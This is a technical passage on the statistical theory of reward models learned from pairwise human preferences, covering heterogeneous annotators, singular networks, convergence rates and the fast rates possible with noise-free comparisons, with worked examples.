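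The exponent in the new bound doesn't depend on the number of features, whereas nonparametric methods that estimate the whole distribution of people's weights typically converge more slowly with each added feature. But the bound's constant includes a ratio of volumes of high-dimensional balls, which can grow exponentially with the number of features.

Minimising the number of errors exactly is computationally hard in general. Aouad and colleagues replace the step function that counts errors with a smooth curve and make it steeper during training. They avoid convex substitutes because the logistic loss is one, and using it would produce the pooled estimate again.

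The experiment used 200 synthetic personas, each based on one person's answers to about 500 interview questions. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a vector of 2,880 weights to each persona and treated the average vector as the truth. With 200,000 training comparisons, the pooled estimate was about 63° from the average and the sign estimator about 41°. The pooled estimate ordered about 12% of pairs differently from the average, compared with about 8% for the sign estimator.

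The personas didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method can help even when that assumption fails. But a language model generated all of the preferences, and an error of 41° is still large. The sign estimator also did better than an algorithm that sorted annotators into two, three or five groups, even though that algorithm knew who gave each answer. According to the summary of the ICML 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator*, the method predicted preferences more accurately than the standard approach on real human feedback.

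### Other information about disagreement

Without symmetry, estimating the average reward requires more than one choice from each anonymous person. In the 40–60 example, a person asked twice would give the same answer about 87% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone had the same 46.9% probability of choosing A. Asking each person twice would show that people disagree, but it generally wouldn't be enough to determine the average reward.

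Echenique, Fallah and colleagues propose recording how long people take to answer. In their model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences lead to faster decisions. They report that choices and response times together give a consistent estimator of the average preference. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* also concludes that training a language model for the average reward requires information about the annotators, and that the optimal model can be learned consistently with full feedback from every type of user.

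A developer can also choose a different target. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, minimise the largest regret of any group, where regret is how much a group loses compared with its preferred outcome. If the developer has to pick one response in the 40–60 example, this rule selects A, because the majority would lose 2 with A while the minority would lose 5 with B. But the rule requires estimates of each group's preferences, which the pooled data don't provide.

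### Less variance around the same limit

Ye and colleagues accept the pseudo-true parameter as the target and estimate it more precisely. Their method assumes that the developer knows the reference policy, the language model that generated the responses, and can therefore sample new pairs from the same distribution. They first train a more flexible auxiliary model of people's choices, which need not be based on rewards. They then fit the reward model by minimising

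$$\tilde L_n(\theta)=L_n(\theta)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n a_\theta(x_i,y_i,y_i')+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\big[a_\theta(x_i,y,y')\big],$$

where $a_\theta$ is the expected loss on a pair according to the auxiliary model, and the last expectation is over new pairs from the reference policy. The two added terms have the same expectation, so they cancel on average and leave the target unchanged.

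The added terms reduce the variance because a misspecified model has systematic errors that differ between pairs. By chance, a sample may contain too many pairs of one kind, which pulls the estimate towards the best fit for those pairs. They correct for this imbalance. If the model is correct, the expected gradient at the true parameter is zero on every pair, so there is nothing to correct.

In the earlier example of a reward based on correct facts, the sandwich formula gave a standard error of 0.0235 at 10,000 comparisons. A developer who had an accurate auxiliary model and knew the true shares of pairs that differ by one fact and by three facts could reduce the standard error to 0.0226, which lowers the variance by about 8%. The estimate would still converge to 0.82.

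Ye and colleagues prove that the variance reduction is of order $1/n$, apart from smaller terms and a term for errors in the auxiliary model. If the reward model is correct, the estimator remains consistent when either the reference policy or the auxiliary model is accurate. If the reward model is misspecified, using the wrong reference policy can change the estimator's limit, because it changes the weight on each pair.

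On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, responses from language models trained with this method beat those from baseline methods in 77% to 81% of comparisons. The theorems don't predict gains of this size. They show that a language model's expected shortfall from the best achievable reward comes partly from the variance of the estimate and partly from the pseudo-true parameter itself. The method reduces the part due to variance, but the other part stays the same no matter how many comparisons the developer collects.

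## Do the conditions hold when the reward model is a neural network?

For a neural network, the classical conditions fail for the weights but can still hold for the rewards that the network computes. This failure matters little to developers, who use the rewards and rarely care about individual weights. But the theorems about rewards have their own assumptions, including that training gets close to the minimum of the sample criterion, which often conflicts with how developers train.

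### Different weights, same rewards

A hidden unit in a simple network multiplies its inputs by weights $w$, replaces a negative total with zero, and multiplies the result by an output weight $a$. Multiplying $w$ by any positive number and dividing $a$ by the same number leaves every reward unchanged, so the minimisers form curves in the space of weights. The population criterion is constant along each curve, so its matrix of second derivatives $H$ has a zero eigenvalue. $H$ therefore has no inverse, and the sandwich variance $H^{-1}GH^{-1}$ doesn't exist.

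In practice, most directions can be flat. The network in the simulation by Pukdee and colleagues had 128 inputs, 32 hidden units and 8 outputs, so it had at least 4,352 weights. Its rewards were cosine similarities between the embeddings of 16 vectors, so the 120 pairwise similarities determine every reward. When the Bradley–Terry model is correct, $H$ therefore has at least 4,232 zero eigenvalues.

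A normalisation, such as fixing the length of each unit's input weights, can remove some of this freedom, but it doesn't help when the network has more units than the true reward needs. A spare unit with output weight $a$ and input weights $w$ contributes nothing if either $a = 0$ or $w = 0$, whatever the other is. The criterion is flat to second order in both $a$ and $w$ where these two sets of minimisers cross, at $a = 0$ and $w = 0$.

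### A reward difference equal to θ²

Suppose $a$ and $w$ are single numbers that both equal $\theta$, so that the reward difference between A and B is $\theta^2$. Let the two responses be equally good. The true difference is then 0, annotators choose A half the time, and near the minimum

$$L(\theta) - L(0) \approx \frac{\theta^4}{8}.$$

The second derivative at 0 is zero. The gradient of the loss on every comparison is also zero there, so $G = 0$ and the sandwich formula becomes zero divided by zero.

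If A wins $k$ of $n$ comparisons, the estimate satisfies $\hat\theta_n^2 = \ln\frac{k}{n-k}$ when $k > n/2$, and $\hat\theta_n = 0$ otherwise. The table shows the errors when A's wins are one standard deviation above average, for example 5,050 out of 10,000.

| Comparisons | Error in the reward difference | Error in $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.045 |

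The reward difference converges at the root-n rate, but $\theta$ converges only as $n^{-1/4}$, so reducing the error in $\theta$ tenfold takes 10,000 times as many comparisons. The general formula from the section on rates gives the same exponent, $-1/(2(4-2)) = -1/4$, because the population criterion rises as the fourth power of the distance and the fluctuations grow as its square.

The estimated reward difference still converges at the same rate, but its limiting distribution is no longer normal, because the estimate is exactly zero in about half of all samples. The average excess loss is about $1/(4n)$, half the usual $1/(2n)$, because this network can't wrongly rank B above A.

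If the true reward difference were 1, $\hat\theta_n$ would converge at the root-n rate, with an error of about 0.011 at 10,000 comparisons, although its sign would remain arbitrary. If the true difference were 0.01, the standard error of the reward difference at 10,000 comparisons would be 0.02, so 0.01 couldn't be distinguished from 0 and $\hat\theta_n$ would behave much as it does in the singular case. The normal approximation would become reasonable only after several hundred thousand comparisons. A network with many nearly redundant units could therefore behave like a singular model at any realistic sample size, even if its true weights are not at a singular point.

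### Rewards in place of weights

We can avoid the problem by treating the reward function itself as the parameter. Let $\Delta r$ be the reward difference for a compared pair. We measure the distance between two reward functions by the root-mean-square gap between their values of $\Delta r$ over the comparison distribution. Weights that give the same rewards then count as a single point, and so do reward functions that differ only by a shift that depends on the prompt alone.

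The curvature condition holds with this distance if the Bradley–Terry model is correct and no reward difference exceeds some bound $D$. For one pair with true difference $t_0$, the expected loss has slope zero at $t_0$, and its second derivative is never below $\gamma = \sigma(D)(1-\sigma(D))$. Averaging over pairs gives

$$L(r) - L(r^*) \ge \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta r - \Delta r^*)^2\big],$$

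where $r^*$ is the true reward. Nothing in this inequality depends on the network's architecture. For $D = 2$, $\gamma$ is 0.105.

Consistency is easy to show for a fixed network with bounded weights. The weights lie in a compact set and the loss is continuous in them, so the sample criterion converges uniformly to the population criterion and the excess loss of the estimate goes to zero. If the network can represent the true reward, the inequality implies that the reward differences converge too, even if the weights keep moving between equivalent settings.

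When a network is misspecified, even its rewards may not converge to a single limit. Suppose responses differ only in accuracy in half of the pairs and only in tone in the other half, and people choose the better response 75% of the time in both. A developer fits a linear network but allows only one non-zero weight. Putting $\ln 3$ on accuracy gives an expected loss of 0.628, and so does putting $\ln 3$ on tone. Both rewards minimise the population criterion, and which one minimises the sample criterion depends on chance, however large the sample is. If the class of reward functions were convex, any two minimisers would have to give the same reward difference for every compared pair, but restrictions on a network's size or sparsity usually make the class non-convex.

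### A bound for networks that grow with the data

A fixed network may be too small to represent the true reward. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, let the network grow with the number of comparisons and bound its error. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, the full version of the same work, give the formal conditions:

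- A known, fixed embedding turns each prompt and response into $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward is a function of these numbers.
- That function is Hölder smooth with index $\beta$. For $\beta = 2$, this means roughly that it has bounded second derivatives.
- Preference probabilities are rarely close to 0 or 1. The share of comparisons in which one response has a winning probability below $t$ is at most $Ct^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
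- The network uses the same kind of hidden unit as above. All its weights lie between $-1$ and 1, most of them are zero, and its depth, width and number of non-zero weights grow with $n$ in a prescribed way.
- The training loss exceeds its minimum over such networks by no more, on average, than the order of the bound below.

The expected excess loss, with very large log ratios capped, is then at most a constant times

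$$\rho_n\,\ell\,(\log n)^2, \qquad \rho_n = n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta+d}},$$

where $\ell$ is the depth, which must grow at least like $\log n$.

The condition on probabilities adds little once we assume smoothness. The definition of smoothness that Sun and colleagues use also keeps the reward between $-Q$ and $Q$ for some $Q$, so every response wins with probability at least $1/(1+e^{2Q})$. We can therefore always take $\alpha = 1$, though $C$ then grows like $e^{2Q}$.

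The embedding dimension matters much more. The table uses $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and the smallest allowed depth. Its last column gives the sample size at which $\rho_n$ begins to fall faster than the logarithms grow.

| Embedding dimension | Exponent of $n$ in $\rho_n$ | Data needed to halve $\rho_n$ | Comparisons before the bound starts to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.67 | 2.8 times | 90 |
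| 10 | −0.29 | 11 times | 36,000 |
| 100 | −0.038 | 67 million times | about $10^{34}$ |
| 1,000 | −0.004 | about $10^{75}$ times | about $10^{327}$ |

Language models' embeddings often have thousands of dimensions, so the theorem establishes consistency but can't explain why reward models work with a few hundred thousand comparisons. A useful convergence rate would require further assumptions, such as that the reward depends on only a few directions of the embedding.

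The theorem does improve on treating each pair as a single input. A general classifier would take both embeddings at once, so $2d$ would replace $d$ in the exponent. Scoring both responses with the same network avoids this. For $d = 10$, halving $\rho_n$ takes 11 times as much data with the shared network, but would take 64 times as much with a general classifier.

To convert their bound on the error in probabilities into one on the error in rewards, Sun and colleagues take a square root and divide by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ lies between the true and estimated probabilities. For $\alpha = 1$, the typical error in a reward difference is then of order $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, up to logarithmic factors. Dividing by $p(1-p)$ makes the bound loose when the two rewards are far apart, so they recommend comparing responses with similar rewards. They conclude that the estimate converges to the true reward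 up to an additive constant. This requires comparisons between responses to different prompts, which their set-up allows. If both responses always answer the same prompt, the estimate can still be off by a different constant for each prompt.

Because the theorem assumes a fixed embedding, it applies when a developer freezes a language model and trains a small network on top, but not when the developer also trains the language model, since the embedding then depends on the comparisons. The theorem also assumes a network with most weights forced to zero, which developers don't normally do. Even that network would be large, with about a million non-zero weights for 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 comparisons, ignoring constants.

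### Slow and fast bounds for the same network

Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound that needs neither smoothness nor a particular architecture. It assumes that the class of reward functions is bounded and contains the true one. For responses drawn from a test distribution, the mean squared error in reward differences is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\mathfrak{R}_n + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\eta)}{n}}\right)$$

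with probability at least $1-\eta$. Here $\lambda$ measures how well the compared pairs inform the test pairs. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how closely the class can match random labels: we give each pair a random sign, find the reward function whose differences agree best with the signs, and average the agreement.

For a fixed network with bounded weights, $\mathfrak{R}_n$ is of order $n^{-1/2}$. The second term would keep the bound on the squared error from shrinking faster than $n^{-1/2}$ even if $\mathfrak{R}_n$ were zero, so the guaranteed rate for the typical error in the previous section is only $n^{-1/4}$.

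A localised argument, as described in the section on rates, gives a better bound for the same fixed network. The proof by Sun and colleagues starts from an inequality that Bos and Schmidt-Hieber published in 2022. If the network contains the true reward and training reaches the minimum, that inequality bounds the expected excess loss by a constant times $s\log n/n$, where $s$ is the number of non-zero weights. The typical error in a reward difference is then of order $n^{-1/2}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The argument works even though $H$ is singular, because it relies on a count of the distinct reward functions the network can produce and doesn't require inverting a matrix.

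The constants in the bound are still a problem because they are so large. For a network with 1,000 non-zero weights, two hidden layers and ten-dimensional embeddings, the leading term is about 24 million divided by $n$, the number of comparisons. A model that gives every pair a probability of 50% has an excess loss of at most 0.693, and the bound only falls below this at about 35 million comparisons.

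Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show how curvature can give a fast rate in a model that comparisons alone don't identify. They assume that people's valuations of a response follow a normal distribution with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. The probability of preferring one response to another then depends on the difference in means divided by $\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves this probability unchanged, so the criterion is flat in that direction.

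They remove the flat direction with two extra labels per response, called anchors. One records whether the response's value exceeds a low threshold, and the other whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are $-1$ and 1, and a response passes the first 84% of the time and the second 31% of the time. The thresholds are then 1 standard deviation below the mean and 0.5 above it. The 2 units between them equal 1.5 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is $s = 1.33$ and the mean is $r = 0.33$.

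With these labels, the population criterion rises at least quadratically in the joint error of $r$ and $\log s$. The bound holds over the whole bounded class, so the proof needs no separate consistency step. If $R$ is the joint error, the criterion rises by at least $cR^2$. With $K$ coefficients and $n$ labels of each type, the fluctuation is at most of order $R\sqrt{K/n} + K/n$. Leaving approximation error aside, the rise can't exceed the fluctuation at the estimate, so

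$$cR^2 \le C\left(R\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}} + \frac{K}{n}\right),$$

which makes $R$ at most of order $\sqrt{K/n}$. Letting $K$ grow to reduce the approximation error gives the rate $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $\alpha$ is now the smoothness of $r$ and $\log s$. This is the same exponent as in the reward bound above, without the logarithms.

The proof establishes the exponent but gives almost no guarantee at practical sample sizes. For example, if $r$ and $\log s$ are between $-1$ and $1$ and the thresholds are $-1$ and $1$, the formula gives $c \approx 10^{-17}$.

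The theorem also describes a different estimator from the one Fang and colleagues trained. It assumes fixed features and functions that are linear in their coefficients, such as splines, but Fang and colleagues trained a language model together with two output layers. The theorem also assumes that anchor labels vary with people's valuations. They produced these labels by applying thresholds to scores from another reward model or a language-model judge, so each response has one fixed label.

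### When training fits every label

All these bounds require an estimate near the minimum of the sample criterion. Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect training to reach the global minimum. With a flexible network, reaching it would often also be undesirable.

In a typical dataset, each response appears in one pair and each pair has one label. Such labels can't form a cycle, so a flexible enough network can score every labelled winner above its loser. The data are then separated, as with the five unanimous annotators in the two-response example, and the loss has no finite minimiser. The bound from Pukdee and colleagues also becomes vacuous, because a network that can fit any labels can fit random signs, which keeps $\mathfrak{R}_n$ at its largest possible value.

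Such a network behaves like the lookup table in the section on consistency. Suppose again that annotators choose the favourite in every pair 75% of the time, and that the network scores each labelled winner $t$ higher than the loser. A new annotator then agrees with the stored label with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$.

| Reward difference $t$ | Training loss | Expected loss on fresh answers to the same pairs |
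|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.51 | 0.470 | 0.662 |
| 1.10 | 0.288 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 3.75 |

If training increases $t$ gradually, the training loss keeps falling while the loss on fresh answers falls slightly and then rises. A developer who watches the loss on fresh answers would stop at $t = 0.51$. The stopping rule then determines the estimate, because the sample criterion has no minimiser. Early stopping can also violate the last condition of Sun and colleagues' theorem. If the allowed networks could fit nearly every label, stopping at a training loss of 0.470 would leave the loss almost 0.470 above its minimum, and that gap wouldn't shrink as comparisons accumulate.

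Stopping early improves the loss but doesn't make this estimator consistent. The estimated difference for each pair is still either +0.51 or −0.51, while the true difference is 1.10 in favour of the better response. Adding new pairs doesn't correct the estimates for the old ones. To correct them, the network has to give similar responses similar rewards, so that labels on many pairs help estimate the same reward difference. In the theorems, smoothness and limits on network size ensure this.

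Collecting several labels per pair only partly solves the problem of infinite reward differences. With four labels per pair, as in MultiPref, all four agree about 32% of the time even when the true probability of preferring the favourite is 75%. A network that memorises labels would still give those pairs an infinite reward difference.

A penalty works like a stopping rule. If we add $\lambda t^2$ to the loss on each pair, $\lambda = 0.37$ gives the best value, $t = 0.51$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the network reaches $t = 2.8$, where the loss on fresh answers is 1.11, much worse than guessing. For a model with a fixed number of parameters, the penalty should shrink to zero as the sample grows. Here the best penalty stays at 0.37 because every new pair adds its own parameter.

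The architecture also changes the effect of the usual penalty on squared weights. When the reward difference is $\theta^2$, a penalty of $\lambda\theta^2$ is proportional to the reward difference, not to its square. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(\hat\theta^2) = k/n - \lambda$ if the right side exceeds one half, and $\hat\theta = 0$ otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a response that wins 75% of its comparisons gets a fitted probability of 74%, but one that wins 50.9% gets exactly the same reward as its opponent.

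Many developers avoid memorisation by using each comparison only once. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with up to 72 billion parameters in a single pass over 15 million pairs of forum answers. Each comparison is independent of the current weights when the optimiser first reaches it, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the population gradient. Training therefore optimises the population criterion directly instead of minimising the sample criterion, so the result isn't strictly an M-estimator. Its error depends on the learning rate and the number of updates as well as on the data.

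The largest WorldPM run shows how much this can matter. It used about 10,000 pairs per update, so it had only about 1,500 updates. After about 12.6 million pairs, the training loss dropped suddenly while the gradient briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences. Whatever the cause, the network could have achieved a lower loss just before the drop with the data it had already processed.

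A singular model can produce a similar pattern. Let the reward difference be $\theta^2$ again, but let A win 75% of the time. At $\theta = 0$ the gradient is zero, but the loss is 0.693, above its minimum of 0.562. Gradient descent with small steps from $\theta = 0.0001$ spends about 70% of its time on the first 2% of the improvement, then makes nearly all the rest quickly. Nobody has shown that this explains the drop in WorldPM, but the example shows that a plateau in the loss doesn't imply that more training or data would be useless.

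### Measured learning curves

Researchers have measured how reward models improve with more comparisons, but few of the results translate into a rate of convergence. An early fit comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which used comparisons for helpfulness only:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}.$$

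Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, ten times as many comparisons add about 3.5 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters add about 1.6. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily large datasets. If annotators chose the more popular option in every pair 75% of the time, no reward model could predict more than 75% of their choices on average, but at $P = 10^{11}$ the formula gives more than 75% beyond about 590,000 comparisons. On a second dataset, of summaries, behaviour changed too sharply between smaller and larger models for the researchers to make simple predictions.

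Held-out loss follows the theory more closely. Wang and colleagues measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets as training continued. On three sets with deliberately flawed answers, the loss fell as a power of the number of pairs for all model sizes. On questions with verifiable answers, the loss followed a power law on more test sets for larger models than for smaller ones. The loss showed no clear trend on subjective preferences.

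The estimates may still have converged despite the missing trend. The training pairs came from votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and the test pairs came from elsewhere. A model can approach the minimum of the population criterion for its training data without getting better at predicting a different population's choices. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the result to style, because larger training runs made the models more neutral about style, while some subjective test sets reward particular styles, such as longer answers.

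*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) also fits power laws to validation loss, with an $R^2$ of 0.989 for model size and 0.991 for compute. Neither fit isolates the effect of adding comparisons while the network stays fixed, which is what a rate of convergence describes.

Even a power law that fits the loss well as a function of the number of comparisons, $n$, can have a misleading exponent, because randomness in people's answers sets a floor on the loss. Suppose the floor is 0.562 and the excess loss above it is $500/n$, as for a regular model with 1,000 parameters. The total loss falls from 0.612 at 10,000 comparisons to 0.567 at 100,000. A power law fitted to these two values has an exponent of −0.033, although the excess loss shrinks as $1/n$. Recovering the correct exponent requires estimating the floor too, and a small error in that estimate changes the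 exponent considerably.

The simulation by Pukdee and colleagues avoids this difficulty because the true reward is known. As noted in the previous section, its reward error fell only as about $n^{-0.13}$ when the model was correct. This is slower than the $n^{-1/4}$ rate in their upper bound, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because a bound with a large constant can stay above the errors throughout the measured range even if it falls faster than they do.

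The most detailed recent curve measures a different outcome. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, used them to select responses, and measured the highest gain in the large model's score. Curves in $\sqrt{\log n}$ and $\log n$ fitted the gains almost equally well, with $R^2$ values of 0.992 and 0.990, so the data barely distinguish between them. A curve in $\sqrt n$ fitted worse, with an $R^2$ of 0.803.

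Such slow growth doesn't mean the reward model converges slowly. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain is limited even for someone who extracts all the information in the comparisons. A dataset of $n$ comparisons involves at most $2n$ responses. If their rewards are independent and normally distributed, the best response is on average at most about $\sqrt{2\ln(2n)}$ standard deviations above the mean. This limit rises only from 3.8 at 600 comparisons to 5.2 at 300,000, so the gain would flatten out even for a developer who knew every compared response's exact reward.

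## Can reward learning beat the root-n rate?

The error in a reward model's parameters can shrink like $1/n$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$, but only if annotators' choice probabilities jump where two responses have equal reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these probabilities pass smoothly through one half, so the root-n rate is the best possible. The model's ranking of responses can still improve faster than its reward values.

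### Answers without noise

Suppose an annotator has an ideal length $\theta$ for an answer, measured as a fraction of the maximum, and always prefers the response whose length is closer to it. If she prefers the shorter of two responses, $\theta$ lies below the midpoint of their lengths, and otherwise it lies above. Each comparison therefore rules out every value on one side of the midpoint.

Let the $n$ midpoints be spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The values still possible after $n$ comparisons form the gap between the nearest midpoint below $\theta$ and the nearest one above. The probability that no midpoint lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ above $\theta$ is

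$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-n\varepsilon},$$

so the nearest one is about $1/n$ away on average, and the same holds below. Unless $\theta$ is close to 0 or 1, the gap averages about $2/(n+1)$, which is 0.02 at 100 comparisons and 0.0002 at 10,000. This is twice the average spacing between neighbouring midpoints, because $\theta$ is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one. The middle of the gap misses $\theta$ by about 0.005 on average at 100 comparisons. A hundred times as much data makes the estimate a hundred times as accurate, where the root-n rate would give a factor of ten.

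### Samples and preferences that share a parameter

*Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) proves that this can happen in a broader class of problems. The learner sees pairs of independent draws from an unknown distribution $p_\theta$ and, for each pair, a preference that depends on the same $\theta$. In the paper's main examples, the preferred draw is the one with the higher density under $p_\theta$. If $p_\theta$ is normal with unknown mean $\theta$ and variance 1, that is the draw closer to the mean, so we again learn from each preference on which side of the pair's midpoint $\theta$ lies.

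The average of the draws alone estimates the parameter with variance $1/(2n)$. If the preferences are noisy and follow the logistic formula, one can add the Bradley–Terry loss to the negative log-likelihood of the draws. The resulting M-estimator has a smaller asymptotic variance than the average, but only by about 15% for the normal distribution, based on the values that Jourdan and colleagues report. In many pairs the two draws have similar densities, so the preference between them is nearly random.

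Noise-free preferences reduce the variance of the same M-estimator further, but its error still shrinks only like $n^{-1/2}$. Near a tie, the logistic loss is about 0.69 whichever draw the annotator prefers, so contradicting an answer barely increases the loss. The M-estimator can therefore return a value that some answer has already ruled out. The logistic loss is also the wrong model for noise-free answers. Jourdan and colleagues prove that the estimate still converges to the true parameter for normal and Laplace distributions, where the errors cancel by symmetry, but it can fail to do so for other distributions.

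To get the faster rate, they keep only the parameters that agree with every answer, and from these choose the one that gives the draws the highest likelihood. Every parameter in this feasible set minimises the share of misordered pairs, which is the criterion of Manski's maximum score estimator, although they describe their approach as going beyond M-estimators. This criterion gives the slow rate $n^{-1/3}$ under smooth noise and $1/n$ without noise.

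For the normal distribution, the range of feasible values is about $3.5/n$ wide on average, which is 0.035 at 100 comparisons and 0.00035 at 10,000. The standard errors of the average of the draws at those sample sizes are 0.071 and 0.0071.

Jourdan and colleagues' general theorem has four main conditions:

- Every wrong parameter misorders some pairs with positive probability.
- Replacing the preference function by its linear approximation around the true parameter never rules out more parameters than the real answers do.
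- For every direction in which one could move away from the true parameter, some pairs give answers that limit the movement.
- Pairs that limit it to a very short distance are common enough. The distance at which a random pair rules out further movement must have a positive density at zero.

With a single parameter, every feasible value is then within

$$\frac{A}{n}\log\frac{2}{\delta} + \frac{C}{n^2}\Big(\log\frac{2}{\delta}\Big)^2$$

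of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$, once $n$ is large enough. The constant $A$ is small when near-ties are common. The proof follows the calculation for the ideal length, with a general density of cut-offs in place of the uniform one.

No method can improve on the $1/n$ rate here by more than a constant factor. Moving the parameter by a small distance $t$ changes the answers for a share of pairs proportional to $t$. If $t$ is much smaller than $1/n$, the sample probably contains none of those pairs, and the draws themselves reveal only differences of order $n^{-1/2}$ or larger.

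With more parameters, it takes more comparisons to beat the root-n rate. For a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, the upper bound on the error is of order $d^{3/2}/n$, ignoring logarithms, which is below the usual $\sqrt{d/n}$ only when $n$ exceeds about $d^2$. With 1,000 dimensions, that is about a million comparisons. The lower bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$, so the exact dependence on dimension remains open. In simulations with 20 dimensions, an arbitrary feasible parameter did badly in small samples. The feasible parameter with the highest likelihood did best, and for normal distributions it is never further from the truth than the average of the draws.

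### Labels for single responses

*Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (Jourdan and Flammarion, 2026) extends the result from comparisons to binary labels. A label marks a draw as good if its density exceeds a threshold. For a normal distribution, the good draws are those within some distance $c$ of the mean, so if $c = 0.67$, a good draw at 1.2 restricts the mean to between 0.53 and 1.87.

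Their proof has two steps. First, with high probability, every parameter that agrees with all $n$ labels mislabels at most a share of order $\log n/n$ of new draws. Second, if a parameter at distance $t$ from the truth mislabels at least a share proportional to $t$, then every parameter that agrees with all the labels is within a distance of order $\log n/n$ of the truth. When the mislabelled share grows only like $t^\kappa$, the same argument gives a rate of $n^{-1/\kappa}$, up to logarithms. So even without noise, the rate can fall back to root-n ($\kappa = 2$) if the boundary barely moves when the parameter changes.

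Labels can be informative when comparisons are not, and vice versa. For an exponential distribution, smaller values always have higher density, so comparisons carry no information about the parameter. Labels do, because the cut-off between good and bad depends on the parameter. For a normal distribution with a threshold above its highest density, every draw is labeled "bad", but comparisons still work. If the threshold is unknown, pairing each good draw with each bad one gives comparisons that don't involve the threshold. Jourdan and Flammarion prove that using these comparisons keeps the fast rate for normal and Laplace distributions.

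### Distance from ordinary reward learning

In reward learning, a language model usually generates the responses, while the reward parameters describe annotators. Jourdan and colleagues call their sampling assumption unrealistic for a fixed preference dataset. They argue that repeatedly training a model on its own responses could approach their setting if the model class contains the true distribution and the responses stay diverse. However, they don't claim that their estimator suits real language models.

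The ideal-length example didn't need that assumption, since the midpoints came from a uniform distribution whatever $\theta$ was. A more serious obstacle is that noise-free comparisons, like the maximum score criterion, can't determine the scale of a linear reward $\theta^\top\phi$. Jourdan and colleagues encounter the same problem when the reward is the log-density of a normal distribution relative to a fixed reference model, which resembles the reward in direct preference optimization. The preference then depends only on the sign of $(x-y)^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$, where $\theta_0$ is the reference parameter, so the distance from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$ remains unknown.

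The direction of $\theta$ can still converge quickly. With two features and feature differences pointing equally often in every direction, the feasible directions span an angle of about $2\pi/n$ on average, or 3.6° at 100 comparisons. But these answers can't determine reward sizes, which a developer may need, for instance to balance reward against a penalty.

New pairs are also essential. With a finite set of responses, the feasible set stops shrinking once annotators have compared every pair.

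### A jump at the tie

The fast rate doesn't require perfect answers. Suppose the annotator, whose ideal length is $\theta$, chooses the wrong response with a constant probability $\rho$ below one half, however close the two responses are. As the midpoint of the two lengths rises past $\theta$, the probability that she chooses the longer response jumps from $1-\rho$ to $\rho$.

Requiring the parameter to agree with every answer no longer works. With $\rho = 0.05$, the true $\theta$ agrees with all of 100 answers only 0.6% of the time. Minimising the number of disagreements does work, and its error is again of order $1/n$ by the change-point argument in the section on rates. The constant gets worse as $\rho$ rises. It takes roughly $1/(1-2\rho)^2$ answers close to $\theta$ for the correct ones to outnumber the mistakes, which is 4 at an error rate of 25% and 100 at 45%. For more general models,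 Jourdan and Flammarion argue heuristically that estimators that allow some wrong answers may keep the $1/n$ rate, but leave the proof to future work.

A Bradley–Terry annotator's choice probability has no such jump. Suppose the reward is minus a constant times the squared distance between a response's length and $\theta$, and the two responses in every pair differ in length by the same amount. She then chooses the longer response with probability $\sigma(\beta(\theta-m))$, where $m$ is the midpoint of the two lengths and $\beta$ measures how sharply her choices respond to $m$. With $\beta = 50$, she chooses the better response 99.3% of the time when the midpoint is 0.1 from $\theta$, but only 62% of the time when it is 0.01 away. The comparisons with midpoints closest to $\theta$, which would locate it most precisely, are therefore the least reliable.

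For large $\beta$, the average information per comparison is about $\beta$, so the standard error is $1/\sqrt{\beta n}$. The table gives the standard deviation of the error in $\theta$.

| Choices | 100 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons | 1,000,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.007 | 0.00007 | 0.0000007 |
| $\beta = 1{,}000$ | about 0.007 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |
| $\beta = 50$ | 0.014 | 0.0014 | 0.00014 |

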